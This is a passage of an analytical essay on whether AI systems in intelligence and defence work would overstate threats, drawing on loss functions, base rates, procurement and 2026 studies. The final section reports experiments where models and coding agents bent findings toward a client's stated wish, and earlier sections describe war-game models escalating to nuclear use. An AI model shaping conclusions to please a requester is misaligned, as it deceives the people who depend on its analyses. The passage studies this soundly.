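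Agencies are adopting these tools before they have settled how to check them. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said his agency can't wait for a risk-free approach, which he thinks doesn't exist (DiMolfetta 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). The contributor to The Cipher Brief writes that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. The same essay lists open questions, including how to validate an AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to attach to it.

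On this view, AI systems would inflate threats even though they have no budgets to defend or promotions to win, because people with a stake in the assessments can shape what the systems write without lying. These people can set the penalties for error, choose the training documents, rate the drafts, pick which system to buy or word the question. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on a model tuned to military or procurement aims, so most of the case rests on arithmetic and on analogy with human analysts.

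### Penalties that favour a high number

Suppose a developer trains a system to estimate an enemy's missiles and scores its errors with an asymmetric loss, in which an underestimate costs more than an overestimate of the same size. Each missile the system misses costs *u*, and each missile it wrongly adds costs *o*. Raising the estimate by one missile saves *u* if the true number is higher and costs *o* if it is not. The system should keep raising its estimate until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

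*u* × (chance that the truth is above the estimate) = *o* × (chance that the truth is below it)

The two sides balance when the chance that the truth is below the estimate equals *u*/(*u* + *o*). Statisticians call that estimate a quantile. If underestimating is nine times as bad as overestimating, the best report is the 0.9 quantile, the number to which the system assigns a 90 percent chance of being too high.

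The effect can be large when the evidence is thin. Suppose a system's estimate of the number of missiles follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 50, so the true number is as likely to be at least double the median as it is to be at most half. If the standard deviation is 1 on the natural logarithmic scale, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true number is between 18 and 136. The 0.9 quantile is 50 × *e*^1.28, or about 180. A system that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore report 180, even though its median estimate was 50.

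The best report depends on both the penalties and the uncertainty:

| Cost of underestimating to overestimating | Report with less uncertainty (log standard deviation 0.5) | Report with more uncertainty (log standard deviation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 to 1 | 70 | 98 |
| 9 to 1 | 95 | 180 |
| 19 to 1 | 114 | 259 |

This is a mathematical version of the view that high estimates reflect caution under secrecy. The caution in a machine's estimates could be more open than that of Garthoff's estimators, because the machine's developer has to write the penalties down.

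That openness is also the best reason not to call the result inflation, because a declared safety margin is honest. If the system reports "180, with a central estimate of 50 and a penalty ratio of 9 to 1", a reader can ignore the margin or choose another. A planner who receives only the 180 can't do this. If he takes it for a median, assumes the same uncertainty around it, and adds his own margin at 9 to 1, he will prepare for about 650 missiles, 13 times the system's central estimate.

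Even a declared ratio can reflect the interests of whoever sets it. A military service gets the blame for a surprise attack, while taxpayers bear most of the cost of unnecessary missiles. If the service sets the penalties, it may sincerely choose a ratio of 9 to 1 where a budget office would choose 3 to 1. At the higher uncertainty, that choice alone raises the reported figure from 98 to 180.

Developers can easily weight one kind of error more heavily when they train a classifier or a numerical forecaster, but the weights used in military systems don't appear to be public. The argument applies less directly to language models that draft prose. They usually have no explicit penalty for miscounting missiles, so they would have to learn the same caution from the examples and ratings in their training.

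### When most alarms are false

A classifier can overstate a threat even if it is usually right. Suppose a system examines 10,000 places where an enemy might have put a missile launcher, and 100 of them have one. The system detects 90 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm at 10 percent of the empty places.

If an AI system checks 10,000 places, 100 of which contain a launcher, and classifies 90 percent of both the launchers and the empty places correctly, it will find 90 launchers and miss 10. It will also flag 990 of the 9,900 empty places. Only 90 of its 1,080 alerts, or about 8 percent, will be correct. Counting every alert as a launcher would make the force look almost eleven times its real size.

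The Air Force's long list of suspected missile sites was a human version of this problem. When searchers are looking for something rare, they check so many more empty places than real ones that false alarms outnumber discoveries.

Whether such a system is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed launcher does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the 90 discoveries prevent 810 units of harm and the 990 false alarms cause 990. Acting on every alert would then be worse than switching the system off. The harm prevented equals the harm caused when a missed launcher is 11 times as harmful as a false alarm. An agency that considers it far more than 11 times as harmful could reasonably accept all the false alarms.

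Defenders of such systems can reply that an alert is only a request for a closer look. If a human reviewer is as accurate as the machine and makes mistakes independently of it, the reviewer will confirm 81 real launchers and 99 empty places, so 45 percent of the confirmed alerts will be correct. But the reviewer's mistakes may not be independent. CSET lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, among the problems that users need to guard against, and a reviewer with this bias will remove fewer of the false alarms.

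Analysts can also correct the total without checking each site. They subtract the 1,000 false alarms they would expect if every place were empty, then divide the remaining 80 by 0.8, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This gives 100, the true number. But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the result greatly. If analysts believe the rate is 9 percent when it is really 10, they get 222 launchers. The method therefore needs error rates measured in conditions like those in the field, which are hard to obtain when an adversary hides his weapons.

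False alarms of this kind are honest errors under the definition used here. They become inflation if an office keeps reporting the uncorrected count because the larger number helps it.

### Archives that contain old exaggerations

If many of the assessments in a language model's training text overstated a threat, the model could learn to overstate threats too.

The Pentagon has been preparing to use such text. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that in March 2026 the department was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, including surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Until then, models could read classified documents but not learn from them. The department planned to test the models on unclassified material first. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off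 Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" models, but it is unclear from that phrase what data the developers used. The same month, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that the department could not train a model on classified data in commercial data centres and wanted money for secure ones, according to Harper. A shortage of secure computing power may therefore limit this kind of training for now.

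DIA intends to pair AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) with its older data before giving them specific missions (Executive Gov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*). An agent could repeat a mistake in an old estimate it looks up, even if it was never trained on that estimate.

Two features of archives could make this worse. First, the wording of an old assessment may not show how weak its evidence was. Congressional reviews found that the reporting behind the prewar judgments on Iraqi weapons was much weaker than intelligence officers had realized or admitted, as The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can and Can't Do for US Intelligence* recounts. A model that learned from those judgments alone would learn their confident tone without the later correction. Second, archives repeat claims. If ten memoranda quote one mistaken estimate, a model may treat it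 as ten pieces of evidence.

The closest historical parallel is the set of assumptions about Moscow's aims that American agencies shared in the 1950s. Another is the case of the RAND analysts who saw only the Air Force's estimates.

A complete archive might do little harm, however. It would include the low forecasts of Soviet missiles from the 1960s as well as the high ones from the 1950s, and a model that learned from both might not lean consistently either way. Mixing accurate estimates with inflated ones would also reduce the error. If three estimates in ten were double the true figure and the others were right on average, a model that copied the average would be 30 percent too high, which is serious but much smaller than the 100 percent error in the inflated estimates. Developers could do better by attaching the later outcome to each old estimate, which would let the model learn how such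 estimates go wrong.

The choice of training documents matters more than their age. A model trained mainly on one service's assessments would probably inherit that service's view of the enemy, including the underestimates the service made when it wanted to show that it was winning. Experiments would be needed to show whether training on past assessments shifts a model's estimates this way, and the public accounts of the Pentagon's plans don't describe any.

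### Officers who rate the drafts

Developers often improve a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. If these people are officers in the service that buys the model, the model will learn to write what they approve of.

Officers' approval is an unreliable guide to a draft's accuracy because they usually can't check it quickly against the facts. Martin writes in *AI and Expertise* that intelligence exists because decision-makers must rely on others to see for them. A military planner cannot observe an enemy's missile systems himself, so he has to rate a draft about them by whether it is clear, sounds expert and fits what he already believes. By the time a three-year forecast can be checked, the officer may have changed jobs and the agency may have replaced the model.

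It is often hard to tell afterward whether a warning was false. Suppose a system warns that an attack is likely within a year. If no attack comes, an officer can credit his own readiness with having deterred it. But if the system gives no warning and an attack comes, the system was plainly wrong. Feedback of this kind penalizes missed attacks and almost never penalizes false warnings, so a system tuned on it would learn to warn too often.

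Even a weak preference for high estimates could inflate a model's assessments. Suppose a model's drafts give an average of 100 missiles, with a standard deviation of 20. Officers compare drafts in pairs and choose the one with the higher number 60 percent of the time, though none of them asks for a higher number and each could give a respectable reason for every choice. On average, the higher draft in a pair is 11.3 above the mean and the lower one is 11.3 below, so the chosen drafts average about 102.3. If the developer trains the model to match the chosen drafts and repeats the process ten times, with the same spread and the same officers, the average reaches about 123.

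This resembles the indirect politicization that Rovner describes. It also resembles the budget explanation if the officers' preferences follow their service's interests. In experiments, language models have shifted toward a user's stated view. Some experiments have examined pressure from clients, but none of these used military customers who had tuned a model over a long period.

Officers don't always prefer a higher threat estimate, though. The commanders in Vietnam and the senior officers at Central Command had reason to welcome good news, so tuning an AI system on their approval could have lowered its estimates. Tuning shifts estimates toward what the raters prefer, so it produces inflation only when they prefer high ones. A developer could weaken the effect by collecting ratings from several services and from civilians with no stake in the result.

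The problem is also smaller for things people can count. Satellite images eventually showed how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had, and a developer could score a model on many such questions. People will still be able to dispute why an attack didn't happen, and on questions like that, the answers they approve of can be furthest from the truth.

### Buying the most alarming system

A purchase can introduce bias even if every system on offer is honest and the buyer never changes the one he chooses. Suppose five companies offer systems that estimate missile forces. The errors in their estimates are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered on zero, so no system is biased in advance. The buyer tests all five on one question and buys the one that gives the highest estimate.

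The highest of five random errors is usually positive. The probability that all five fall below some value *m* is the probability that a single error does, raised to the fifth power. On average, the highest error is 1.16 standard deviations above zero. If the true number is 100 missiles and the standard deviation is 20, the estimate from the buyer's chosen system will average about 123. The excess rises with the number of candidates, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 1.54 with ten.

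Statisticians would object that the chosen system may not keep overestimating. Part of its error on the trial question was luck, which won't carry over to the next question. If half the variance in the errors comes from lasting differences between the systems, the expected excess on later questions is half as large, or about 12 missiles. If all the variance comes from luck, the chosen system is unbiased. The systems may also share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text, and the buyer's choice can add to the excess only to the extent that the systems differ.

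That protection disappears if an officer can consult several models every time. GenAI.mil now offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley*. An officer who put each question to all three and kept the highest answer would overestimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, even if no model had a lasting bias. Reporting all three answers or their average would avoid this.

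The nearest historical case is Team B, whose sponsors picked its members for their scepticism. The purchase argument also fits the budget explanation, because a military service that wants missiles has a reason to prefer the system that finds more enemy missiles. The people who build the systems may not share that motive.

There is no public evidence that any agency has chosen an AI system because its estimates were alarming. In the best-documented recent choice, which had another cause, the Pentagon designated Anthropic's products a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Defense One reports. Buyers also care about security, price and speed, and selecting for those would push estimates up only if the systems that did well on them also tended to give higher estimates.

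The speed of purchases makes the risk harder to judge. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that new contracting methods have cut the time to select a vendor from months to less than ten days, and that companies can compete by submitting short videos (Executive Gov). Hurried buyers may never compare the systems' estimates, in which case they can't choose the system with the highest ones. But they are also unlikely to check the estimates against known outcomes, and they may favor the system whose demonstration found the most enemy launchers.

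### Asking only for the worst case

Even an unbiased language model can give a high estimate because of the question it is asked. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model asked for the worst case should give one. Of the ways an AI assessment could become too high, this is the most certain and requires the fewest assumptions about how the model works.

A series of worst-case questions can produce a much more extreme answer than the person asking intended. Suppose an estimate of missile numbers depends on three uncertain quantities: the number of factories, the output of each and the share of missiles that reach the field. The central guesses imply 100 missiles, and each quantity has a 10 percent chance of being more than 1.9 times its central guess. If an officer asks the model for that high value for each quantity and multiplies the answers, the result is nearly 700 missiles.

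If the three quantities are independent and lognormal, the chance that the true force is larger than 684 is only about 1.3 percent. The number with a 10 percent chance of being too low is about 303. The officer asked for a one-in-ten case three times and got roughly a one-in-76 case. He may still call it a one-in-ten case, because that is what he asked for at every step.

This resembles the long-standing confusion between estimates of what an adversary could do and estimates of what it is likely to do. AI changes who can ask for a worst-case judgment and how quickly they get it. The contributor to The Cipher Brief imagines a commander who asks an AI system for a current threat picture half an hour before a meeting, and says that parts of this already exist. A commander who consults only an AI system gets an answer that no other agency has had a chance to dispute.

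The person asking may also be preparing a budget. According to Executive Gov, Stanley says that Maven is spreading from intelligence into modelling, force readiness and budgeting data. Combining this information is useful because planners should know which weapons would meet which threat. But it could also let an office that wants a weapon word its question so that the answer justifies the weapon, much as the Air Force once measured the threat that its own bombers would counter. No public record shows that anyone has used Maven this way.

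Worst-case questions can be legitimate. An officer who has to protect an airfield needs to know what could hit it, and a model that refused to consider the worst case would be of little use to him. He can avoid misleading others by also asking for the likely figure and keeping both. The assistants that Ellis described could help if, when checking a draft against the CIA's standards, they flagged any worst case given without a central estimate. An assessment that gave 100 as the central figure and labeled 684 as the worst case would not be inflated, but a budget request that gave only the 684 would be if the office that left out the 100 stood to gain from the larger number.

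## The view that AI systems would inflate less, and how models judge rivals unprompted

People who expect AI systems to inflate threats less than human analysts first point out that a model has no promotion to win and no weapons programme to defend. A model counting enemy forces in Vietnam from captured documents would have had no career to lose by reporting a higher number than the command wanted.

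Elbaum and Panter (2025), writing from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, make a version of this argument in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. US national security agencies have begun to use commercial models, and Elbaum and Panter argue that models can process more data than people can, do it faster and "generate ideas without human bias or emotion". They expect officials to use models to summarize documents, predict an adversary's moves and suggest responses, and they call proposals to restrict such uses premature.

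Models learn from text that people wrote, so "without human bias" is an overstatement. Elbaum and Panter themselves warn that a model is only as good as its training data, and that it can invent facts or leave out important ones. A more defensible claim is that a model's bias is easier to find and correct than a general's. Anyone with access can give a model the same evidence again, compare its probability estimates with later events, or ask it to argue for a different conclusion.

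Arguing for a different conclusion used to be slow and expensive. Team B took months and argued only one side. A user can now get a model's best arguments that an estimate is too high and that it is too low within minutes. In 1958, a pause in Soviet missile tests could have meant that the missile was ready, that it was failing or that Moscow was waiting for a better design. But a model that had learned from the American forecasts of the time might have built their shared assumptions into every explanation it offered.

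### Asking the same question again

A model can easily assess the same evidence many times with no memory of its earlier answers, which Sherman Kent's staff could not have done after writing NIE 11-8-59. Averaging the answers removes much of the random error. If a model's estimates of a missile force vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 20, the average of 25 independent runs has a standard deviation of only 4. But averaging does not remove bias, so if the estimates centre on 130 when the true number is 100, more runs will only tend to bring the average closer to 130.

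A model's answers to the same prompt can vary a great deal between runs. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons. They changed the country in charge and added sentences to the scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the crisis scenarios, where the options ran from no escalation to nuclear use, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of prompts. On 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others.

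Part of this variation probably comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A lower temperature would make the answers more alike, but not necessarily better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in crises, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its responses.

Jensen and colleagues collected recommendations, so estimates of a rival's forces might vary more or less than those recommendations did. The variation still matters for a written assessment, because a reader who sees one draft doesn't know what the next run would have produced. It would also let an officer keep the highest of several runs from one model, just as he could keep the highest answer from several models.

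### Forecasts from inside a war

A model can give a probability for almost any question, which makes its forecasts easy to score. Past events are a poor test because the model's training data may include the outcomes. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, reduced this problem by questioning models about the war with Iran that began in late February 2026, after the models' training had ended.

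The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, starting the day before American and Israeli forces struck Iran. For each moment, they gave five models the news published up to then, from a collection that grew from 158 articles to 1,787. The models answered 42 questions that the researchers could later check, such as whether Iran would retaliate and whether gas prices would rise sharply. Each question had at least a week to resolve. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

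The models' probabilities were off by 28 percentage points on average, counting an event that happened as 100 percent and one that did not as 0. Li and colleagues report this as a score of 0.72. A model that answered 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.50. The models scored highest, at 0.79, on questions about the war's economic effects. They scored lowest, at 0.67, on two groups of questions: whether the war would cross new thresholds or draw in more countries, and political signals and Iran's leadership. Threat assessments usually deal with questions like these, where the answer depends on what somebody intends.

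The score also rewards overconfidence. A model that assigns an event a 70 percent probability has an expected score of 0.58 if it reports 70 percent, but 0.70 if it reports 100 percent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can make a model look better than its reasoning deserves, and they advise against using the scores to rank models. A model that overstated the certainty of threats could therefore score well.

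At every moment the researchers also asked whether the conflict would become a global war. They did not score this question, but none of the models forecast a traditional world war, in which the major nuclear powers fight each other directly. As the fighting spread and the Strait of Hormuz closed, the models began to describe a regional war with global economic effects. These forecasts are only mildly encouraging, because world wars are so rare that a forecaster who never predicted one would almost always be right, and so the result rules out only the crudest kind of exaggeration.

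The individual questions better show whether the models overstated the danger from Iran, and the results are mixed. The worst score, an average of 0.18, came on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. Iran had not withdrawn by the cutoff, so that score means the models gave withdrawal an average probability of about 82 percent. But they discounted Iranian threats of unlimited retaliation and correctly expected Iran to aim mainly at military bases. They gave about a 9 percent chance that someone would use nuclear weapons, and one war without nuclear use can't show whether that was too high.

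The models also made errors in the other direction. On 27 February, three of the five assigned a probability of at least 60 percent to Washington putting sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force, and the strikes began the next day. This error concerned the United States rather than its adversary, but it shows that the models didn't always predict the worst. The overall score doesn't show which kind of error was more common, because it measures the size of each error but not its direction.

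The models may also have seen later news than the study's design allowed, which could have made some questions easier than they looked. In a published answer for 28 February on whether Iran would retaliate, Claude mentioned Iranian missile strikes that had already taken place. It also said that Mojtaba Khamenei had become supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. Perhaps a news site had updated an old article without changing its date.

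Li and colleagues did not put the same questions to human analysts, so 0.72 doesn't show that a model would do better than an intelligence agency. They cite a 2024 benchmark, ForecastBench, on which models did substantially worse than expert human forecasters, but that comparison is two years old. They also cite a 2025 test, EvolveCast, in which models revised their forecasts too little and too inconsistently when given new evidence. If current models still do this, a planner who relied on one would get threat estimates that fell too slowly, as the Air Force's missile forecasts did, even though the model had no budget to protect.

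### Aggressive players and accurate forecasts

Most other experiments on models and war put the model in charge of a country and record what it does. These experiments have found a good deal of escalation. A model can choose to escalate without overestimating its rival, so the results don't by themselves show that models exaggerate threats, though people sometimes read them that way.

Suppose an enemy attack would do a country 100 units of harm and a first strike that prevents it would do 40. A leader who wants to minimize harm to the country should strike if he thinks the chance of an attack is above 40 percent. One leader strikes because he puts the chance at 60 percent. Another puts it at only 20 percent, but he also strikes because he cares less about the consequences and counts the harm from a strike as 10. If the true chance is 20 percent, only the first leader has overestimated the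 threat.

To tell them apart, we need their forecasts as well as their actions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) recorded both in 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a fictional nuclear-armed state in a dispute with another. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words, not the scores.

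The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation, followed by how accurately it predicted its opponents' behavior. A positive signed error means the model predicted more aggression than its opponents showed.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
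| Reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Average signed error in points | +6 | +55 | −43 |
| Average size of error in points | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Share of total error from overestimates | 54% | 68% | 28% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Gemini's errors averaged 149 points in absolute value and +55 points with signs included, so overestimates must account for 102 of the 149 points and underestimates for 47.

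Claude crossed the first two thresholds more often than either of the other models, yet its forecasts of its opponents had almost no bias, so its escalation did not come from consistently overestimating their aggression. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents on average but still reached tactical nuclear use in almost two-thirds of its games. Only Gemini combined frequent escalation with a clear tendency to overestimate its opponents, and Payne suggests that the overestimation may help explain the escalation. Despite its record of nuclear use, Claude was probably not the model most likely to inflate a threat.

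GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, it typically peaked at level 175 and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it typically peaked at 900 and won three-quarters of them. Opponents that had learned to predict restraint underestimated it. On the last turn of one game, Gemini judged GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings to be a bluff and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign worth 725 points. A model that overestimates its rivals on average can therefore still fail to predict their most important attack.

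The forecasting figures need some caution. The models did not judge the same opponents. Gemini spent many turns facing GPT-5.2, which was often passive, while GPT-5.2 spent many facing Claude, which often did more than it had announced. That alone would push Gemini toward overestimating its opponents and GPT-5.2 toward underestimating them. Payne also built in random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. In the game just described, an accident raised GPT-5.2's 725 to 1,000, and an accident also raised its action to 1,000 the other time it reached all-out war. Because accidents only raised the level, even a perfect judge of an opponent's intentions would have appeared to underestimate the opponent slightly.

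One of Payne's scenarios resembles the work of an intelligence analyst. The models received a warning of an imminent nuclear attack, based on intelligence described as moderately reliable with significant gaps. Claude pointed out the gaps, said that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent, and opened with the mildest action any model chose in the tournament. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini reasoned that its chance to strike first was disappearing and launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. These are single games, but they show that models can differ in how they respond to a warning based on weak intelligence.

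### How the wording and the role change the answer

Jensen and colleagues' benchmark shows how models choose, but not how accurately they judge a rival, because none of its questions has a correct answer. In the crisis scenarios, the share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ran from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. The researchers then added two sentences to each scenario, one saying that the crisis endangered the state's survival and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and did not fall significantly for any model. Since the two sentences always appeared together, we can't tell whether the danger or the mention of a strike caused the increases.

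The country the models were advising made a larger difference. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models on average recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, and Jensen and colleagues decline to call it bias because they have no neutral standard to compare it with.

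The North Korean figure shows how a model's choice in a role can turn into an estimate of a real country's behavior. Military planners often ask someone to play the enemy in an exercise, and a model is a cheap substitute. If a planner asks a model to act as North Korea's leader and then treats its decisions as a forecast, any excess aggression in the role becomes an overestimate of North Korea's aggression. The planner would have to compare the model's decisions with North Korea's actual conduct to detect this.

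Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play out an American attempt to gain control of Greenland, with roles for the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. The 3,604 games, each five rounds long, produced 108,120 actions. All eight models became more escalatory when the scenario presented American coercion as a real possibility. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, escalation in the English-language games fell back nearly to the usual level.

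Coercive framing affected every model in the Greenland game, while Jensen and colleagues' added sentences significantly affected only three of their eight. One possible reason is that a crisis in the Greenland game lasts several rounds, so a small initial effect can grow as players respond to each other's hostile moves in kind. The models and the wording also differed.

Becoming more hostile toward a state that may be about to use coercion could be a sensible response to the information in the prompt rather than an overestimate. Adl and Williams try to infer from each model's moves how much weight it gives to power, fairness and norms, but moves alone can't separate what a model values from what it expects. A player that expected an American attack might make the same aggressive choice as one that cared little about norms.

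Elbaum and Panter cited the effect of prompt wording to support the optimists' case. They ran a 14-day war game in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight nations, and they scored its actions for escalation. When they told the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, the average score fell 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. The extra instruction was fewer than 50 words long and required no technical skill.

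This is good evidence that a careful user can get a model to escalate less, at least with this model and in a game. It doesn't show that the model then judges its rivals more accurately, because the experiment measured escalation and had no correct answer to compare it with. If the rival was preparing to attack, considering de-escalation could have made the model's judgment worse. A user who wanted alarming answers could presumably get them by putting a different 50 words in the prompt.

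### From a game to a written assessment

Unlike an analyst writing an assessment, Payne's models had to choose an action every turn, often with territory at stake and sometimes with a deadline that would make a loss final. Some of their instructions also encouraged aggression, such as a warning to the attacking side that its opportunity might not come again. The models repeated this warning when they explained why they were escalating. We therefore can't treat the nuclear use in these games as what models do without such pressure.

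Models may also seem more extreme when they must choose from a fixed list of options than when they write an assessment, which leaves room for conditions. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 19 percent of responses to crisis scenarios and 39 percent of responses to the other scenarios. The alternatives the models proposed usually combined several of the listed options or attached conditions to one, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

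The war study is closest to an intelligence agency's work, since the models read reports and gave probabilities without having to win anything. Payne's forecasts are the next closest, because they predict a rival's behaviour and he could check them against what the rival did. But both cover a short period, the next week or the next turn. In neither case did a model have to estimate how many missiles an adversary had hidden or would build in three years, as the missile-gap estimators did.

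Neither study found an upward bias common to all models. Payne's results suggest that the direction of the error can depend on the model, although his models faced different opponents. If those differences hold outside his games, an agency that replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Flash would get higher estimates of a rival's aggression, even though the rival's behavior hadn't changed and nobody had asked for a higher figure. This would be an honest error unless someone had chosen the new model because it gave higher estimates.

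## Whether AI analysts bend findings toward what the client wants

The two predictions about AI differ most clearly when an officer gives a model evidence and mentions what he hopes it will show. If models inflate threats as the armed services did, the finding should shift toward what he hopes for, but if having no budget or career protects models from this bias, the finding should still match the evidence.

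Researchers tested this several times in 2026, using data on subjects such as hospital prices and public opinion rather than missiles. The results mostly contradict the optimists, because models often changed a conclusion when a client asked for a particular one. Telling a model that it held a certain belief had little effect on its conclusions, though only one experiment tried this.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, but *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that they use the word for anything from agreeing with a false claim to praising the user too much. The narrower question here is whether the finding changes when the evidence stays the same and only the client's wish changes.

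### Hospital prices with a known answer

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. Because they generated the data, they knew the right answer. After the merger, prices rose by about 8 percent in cardiology, 10 percent in maternity and 7 percent in the emergency room, and did not change in three other departments. The increases phased in over many months and, by the end of the period, averaged 4.17 percent across all six departments.

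They gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all of which could write and run code, along with one of three requests. In the neutral request, the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other two, the user wanted to show that they do or that they do not. Ten models answered each request 30 times, and the four Google models answered each 15 times. Allen and Peterson then relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue and ran everything again, for a total of 2,160 responses, half of them about hospitals.

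The most accurate models generally gave higher estimates when the user wanted to show an increase and lower estimates when the user wanted to show no increase. The drop in the second case was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. The shop data produced the same pattern. GPT-5.2 extracted the findings from the responses without being shown which model or request had produced them, and a human assistant who checked 46 of them mostly agreed with its extractions.

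Allen and Peterson conclude that accuracy and stability trade off, because the models that did best on the neutral request were often the ones that moved most under pressure. Their measure of stability may exaggerate this. It uses only the request to show no increase, and it calculates movement as a proportion:

movement = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

A model whose estimate drops from 4 percent to 1 percent has moved by 75 percent on this measure, while one whose estimate drops from 20 percent to 16 percent has moved by only 20 percent, despite falling by more percentage points. The true effects were small, so accurate models started from small numbers and any change looked large. The measure also averages over all six departments, including the three where the right answer was zero. If a model's estimate for one of those drops from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent,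 the measure records a 50 percent change.

A separate nine-point score for the quality of each analysis doesn't have this problem. It also fell most for the models that did best on the neutral request, though their higher starting scores left more room for a drop. The results are fairly good evidence that ability did not protect a model from pressure, but weaker evidence that ability makes a model more pliable.

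A careful analyst could defend several answers to the hospital question. By the end of the period, the increase was about 8.3 percent in the affected departments and 4.17 percent across all departments. Standard methods that average over the whole period after the merger give 1.8 or 2.2 percent. An analyst can give a client the large or small number the client wants and still be correct, as long as the analyst says what it measures. The same was true of estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could have and how many it was likely to have. But none of these methods gives zero, and the models' answers moved toward zero when they were asked to show no increase.

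The client's wish occasionally improved the analysis. Few models identified that the price increases had phased in slowly, and those that did were mostly newer ones whose user wanted to show an increase. Accounting for the delay is the right method, and it also makes the effect look larger. A motive can lead an analyst to examine the relevant evidence more closely, so a motive alone doesn't prove that a finding is wrong. For example, the Army and Navy had a motive to report few Soviet missiles, and their estimates came closest to the true number.

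Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful model could present the findings charitably or add caveats, but should not change the size of the effect. They are replying to the objection that the models did nothing improper, since a user who says "I want to show" something may be asking for help with an argument, much as a lawyer asks an assistant for the best case. Their reply is stronger for intelligence than for most other work, because American analysts are told not to shape an assessment for advocacy, and a reader who later finds the figure in an estimate won't know that somebody asked for it.

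### The same estimates, a different verdict

Analysts produce estimates and then interpret them, and pressure could affect either step. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured the two steps separately. They used a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with shared survey data: whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Only 8 of the 72 teams with a recorded verdict had concluded that it does.

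They gave the question to Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that can plan and run a whole analysis on their own. Each agent did the task 20 times under each of three instructions. One was neutral. Another described the agent as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. The last was to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table shows in how many runs the agent concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis.

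| Instruction | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Tells the agent that it believes the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Asks for the results closest to the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Only Claude Code's jump to 18 is too large to be explained by chance. But its estimates barely changed. In an average run, the share that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 19 to 26 percent, which was within the margin of error. Nearly all of its runs endorsed the hypothesis, even though about three-quarters of its estimates did not support it.

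The agents' average estimates did not shift in the expected direction when the prompt gave them an anti-immigration belief. This is the best evidence here for the optimists, although it doesn't show how the agents would respond to a client's belief. Among the human teams, the third with the most anti-immigration views found a significant effect in the expected direction in 28 percent of their estimates, compared with 25 percent for teams with neutral views. That difference is small, though, and a sentence in a prompt may be a weaker influence than a conviction someone has held for years.

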